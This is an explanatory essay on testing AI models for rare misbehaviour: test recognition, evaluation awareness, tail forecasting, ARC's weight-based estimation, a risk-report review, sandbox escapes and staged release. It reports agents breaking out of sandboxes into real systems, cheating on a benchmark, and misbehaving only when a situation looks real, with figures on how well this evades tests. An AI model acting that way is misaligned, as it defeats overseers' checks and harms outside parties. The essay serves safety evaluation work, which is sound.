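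In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 records of real conversations and coding sessions. After showing a model a record, they asked it up to five questions, such as whether the output was more likely to go to a user or to an examiner. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

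Each developer's newest model scored higher than its older ones, rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The real records came from public sources and probably differ from any company's actual traffic.

A rough calculation indicates how much this ability could help a model hide misbehaviour. Suppose the model scores how real each situation looks, its scores for tests and for real use follow bell curves of equal width, and it misbehaves only in the situations with the highest scores.

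| AUROC | Share of real uses in which the model misbehaves | Share of tests in which it misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 10% | 1 in 89 |
| 0.76 | 1% | 1 in 2,300 |
| 0.89 | 10% | 1 in 780 |
| 0.89 | 1% | 1 in 41,000 |

A model in the last row would have about a 98 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, yet it would misbehave ten million times a day in a service with a billion daily uses. It would only have to be selective about when it misbehaved, and could do that without recognising every test. Nobody has shown that a current model follows such a strategy, but the table suggests that a model's imperfect recognition of tests is little reassurance.

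Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper limit on models' ability to recognize tests, because a model that cannot identify a test when asked directly is unlikely to notice one unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. Researchers can avoid this assumption by using a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models separate the two better, and that the improvement follows a power law.

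An ability to recognise tests does not imply that a model thinks about them during its work. The evidence on that comes mainly from models' written reasoning. Li and colleagues summarise two measurements from 2025:

- Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds that the model often understood exactly what such a test was for.
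- Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the document published with the model, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the course of training.

These rates are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Models that answer without first reasoning in writing mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but their behaviour does not clearly show that they are unaware of being tested.

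Researchers have also tested whether the awareness affects behaviour. They found patterns in a model's internal numbers that correspond to "this is a test", strengthened or removed them, and saw safety-relevant behaviour change. Li and colleagues list several studies with this result, including Anthropic's own work on Sonnet 4.5 and, in a system card from April 2026, on Claude Opus 4.7. Awareness therefore helps to cause some of the good behaviour that testers see.

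Why models respond this way is still uncertain. A model may have learned to please examiners when it thinks one is present. Or the internal pattern may also represent something more ordinary, such as "this story is contrived" or "this request is dangerous", and changing the pattern may change the model's caution for that reason. Training on safety tests could teach a model to associate the style of a test with good behaviour, without any plan to deceive. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. But safety training cannot be the whole explanation. Apollo Research reported in 2026 that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being tested and graded after training aimed only at its capabilities.

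To make tests more realistic, OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last answer and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the model that wrote the original conversation. Every judge found real conversations with Claude models more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini models, and the difference persisted even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages. Regenerated conversations are probably still more realistic than invented ones, but a developer cannot assume that a model will take them for real use.

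### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers usually record only whether a model failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by estimating a request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that any one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request for instructions to make chlorine gas might have an elicitation probability of one in a million, so the model would almost certainly refuse in an ordinary test. If the unwanted behaviour is a particular sentence, testers can calculate its probability without sampling answers, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token in the sentence.

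The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p). It takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation and fits a straight line to them:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of requests that score at least ψ, and a and b are chosen to fit the line best. Extending the line estimates the score of the most dangerous request in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest items in a sample, explains why the highest scores should follow such a line for many distributions, though not all.

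If we write the probability as a power of ten, the line means that every tenfold increase in requests divides the size of the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase gives the rest of the table.

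| Number of requests | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 tests would learn from this that a million requests would probably include at least one that produces the behaviour about once in every 15 attempts. Small risks also add up across requests. If each of a million requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, it is almost certain to occur at least once.

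In experiments with Claude models, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests for information about dangerous substances to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across a wider range of settings, the method underestimated the danger in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The team also gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for roles such as health assistant, and used multiple-choice questions to test whether it would seek power or avoid being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of 0.05.

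This method improves on counting failures, but it depends on the same assumption as the 3/n bound, that tests and real use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt or users who find new applications. Their experiments extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation, while going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses means extending six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking this would require millions or billions of requests.

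The method also needs near misses to extrapolate from. A program that sorts every list correctly except those with 4,097 items shows no sign of the fault on other lists, and a model with a similarly sharp trigger would not produce a rising tail of scores. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, its near misses will look safer than they should, and the forecast will understate the risk.

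### Estimates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model will fail without having to observe the model's behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, describes the plan to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the model's weights and a description of the inputs it will receive. Because the model would not be run, it could not recognise that it was being tested, and researchers would not need an example of the failure.

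The two-unit network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) shows how sampling differs from calculating with the network's formula. If x has a standard normal distribution, estimating the average output with a typical error of 0.001 takes about 52,000 runs on random inputs. The formula gives the average without any runs, since the first ReLU averages 0.399 and the second 0.198, so y averages 0.201.

In a deeper network, the numbers passed from layer to layer no longer follow a simple distribution. ARC's method describes each layer's distribution by its *cumulants*, a series of numbers that starts with the mean and variance and then describes finer details of shape. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Keeping more cumulants takes more computation but usually gives a more accurate answer.

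ARC calls an estimator *mechanistic* if it never assumes that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The researcher concedes that this is not yet a precise definition, but gives an example from number theory. Each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 1,000 numbers are checked and 520 score +1 while 480 score −1, a sampler would estimate the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts with the guess that the two scores are equally common and applies the 1,000 results only to the numbers checked, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is also very close to 0.

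Such an estimate relies on guesses such as "the two types are equally common", so it is not a proof. Relying on guesses also makes it more practical than a proof in some cases. Gross and colleagues found that a proof about a network has to assume that the small unexplained errors all point the same way. An estimate may assume that they mostly cancel, which will be right unless something in the network makes the errors line up.

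ARC's *Matching Sampling Principle* is the conjecture that, for every type of network and every level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, averaged over networks with random weights. The main result so far confirms this for *multilayer perceptrons* (simple networks of the kind used in the example) with normally distributed inputs. ARC's algorithm reaches a given accuracy on these networks with less computation than sampling.

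The result does not yet apply to any deployed model, for several reasons:

- Training gives weights a structure that random weights lack, so an estimator needs to know about that structure. ARC's researcher writes that there is no non-trivial example of this that the group fully understands.
- Transformers need estimators of their own.
- Real requests do not follow a known distribution. ARC would learn about them from samples, on the grounds that nature, unlike a trained model, has not been optimised to look good to people.
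- Somebody has to define a catastrophic failure mathematically, which is the specification problem again.

Most cryptographers also believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no practical analysis of the finished network would work. ARC therefore plans to monitor all of training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. It would then train the model until the estimated risk is low enough. The estimate would become a proxy under heavy optimisation, and training could lower it by exploiting the estimator's errors instead of reducing the risk. ARC has not yet built an estimator that can withstand this.

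### METR's review of a risk report

Until such methods work, evaluators have to combine imperfect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its main premises are roughly these:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do much harm.
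3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
4. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has a low expected harm.
5. If some misalignment does exist, safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic supports the third premise partly with its experience of earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini show how to judge such evidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we started with no opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good models would therefore leave the next one with a 1 in 12 chance of failing, which is far from "very unlikely". Even this estimate is optimistic if the new model differs in important ways from the old ones. Anthropic also cites experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the models,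 and its alignment tests. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic did not publish also lowered their opinion of its monitoring.

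The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. Its conclusion depends heavily on the first premise, which becomes weaker as models improve. A test of covert ability can also miss that ability, since a model that has it might be able to hide it.

Cotra similarly writes that the field as a whole has no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Clean results on alignment tests can still lower one's estimate of the risk. How much they should lower it depends on how likely a misaligned model would have been to pass, which no one can yet quantify reliably.

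### The edge of the sandbox

AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into outside systems during tests, so it is an assumption that a sandbox will contain the agent being tested. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

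The boundary can also fail without any effort by the model. In the four incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment online, and the models got into the systems of real organisations. In separate tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

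These cases suggest that a model may be less safe when it believes it is in a test, because it may act more freely if it expects no real consequences, and its belief may be false. A verified gate like Moon and Varshney's would strengthen the sandbox's boundary, but an unnoticed internet connection could let a model bypass the gate.

### Release in stages, and watching real use

In a *staged release*, the developer first gives a model to a small share of users and adds more users only if the model works well. Real users supply the inputs, tools and long conversations that tests lack, and the model can't recognise a test because it is in real use. Evidence also builds up quickly. If the new model handles 0.1 per cent of a billion daily requests, three days without a failure amount to three million trials and lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million.

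Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, a model that has had three million uses without a failure, with no other information, has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of getting through the next billion without one. If the developer releases the model in stages that each double total use, each stage has an even chance of producing the first failure if none has occurred earlier. Staging does not improve the chance of reaching a billion uses without a failure, but the first failure will probably come while the number of users is still small, and the developer can then stop and repair the model.

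The early stages of a release are still only a sample of real use. The first users may be more careful than later ones, and attackers may wait until a model is worth attacking. A stage that lasts a week cannot reveal a problem that takes three months to develop. A model could also recognise a limited release, although this would probably be harder than recognising a test.

Staging works only if somebody notices the failures. If monitors catch a share d of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean uses rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). In ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught 42 to 65 per cent of the cheating on larger software tasks, which would roughly double the bound. That increase would be easy to tolerate, but d is unknown for types of failure that no one has seen before, and it may be close to 0.

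Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for incidents and found three. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts of tests with internet access that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet use and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

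Jones and colleagues suggest using monitoring to predict failures as well as to find them. A developer could track the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic and forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. Because the data come from real use, the forecast would depend less on how closely tests resemble deployment. The developer could also update it as users' habits changed.

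Reviewing transcripts afterwards can only prevent a failure from happening again, whereas a filter that blocks actions can stop the first failure if it recognises it. Neither monitoring nor staging makes it acceptable to discover an irreversible failure by trial. Littlewood and Strigini describe how Britain's nuclear industry handled this problem. Its guidelines did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so any plant that needed a lower risk had to add separate protection. For an email assistant, the equivalent would be a server that keeps a copy of every message the assistant deletes.
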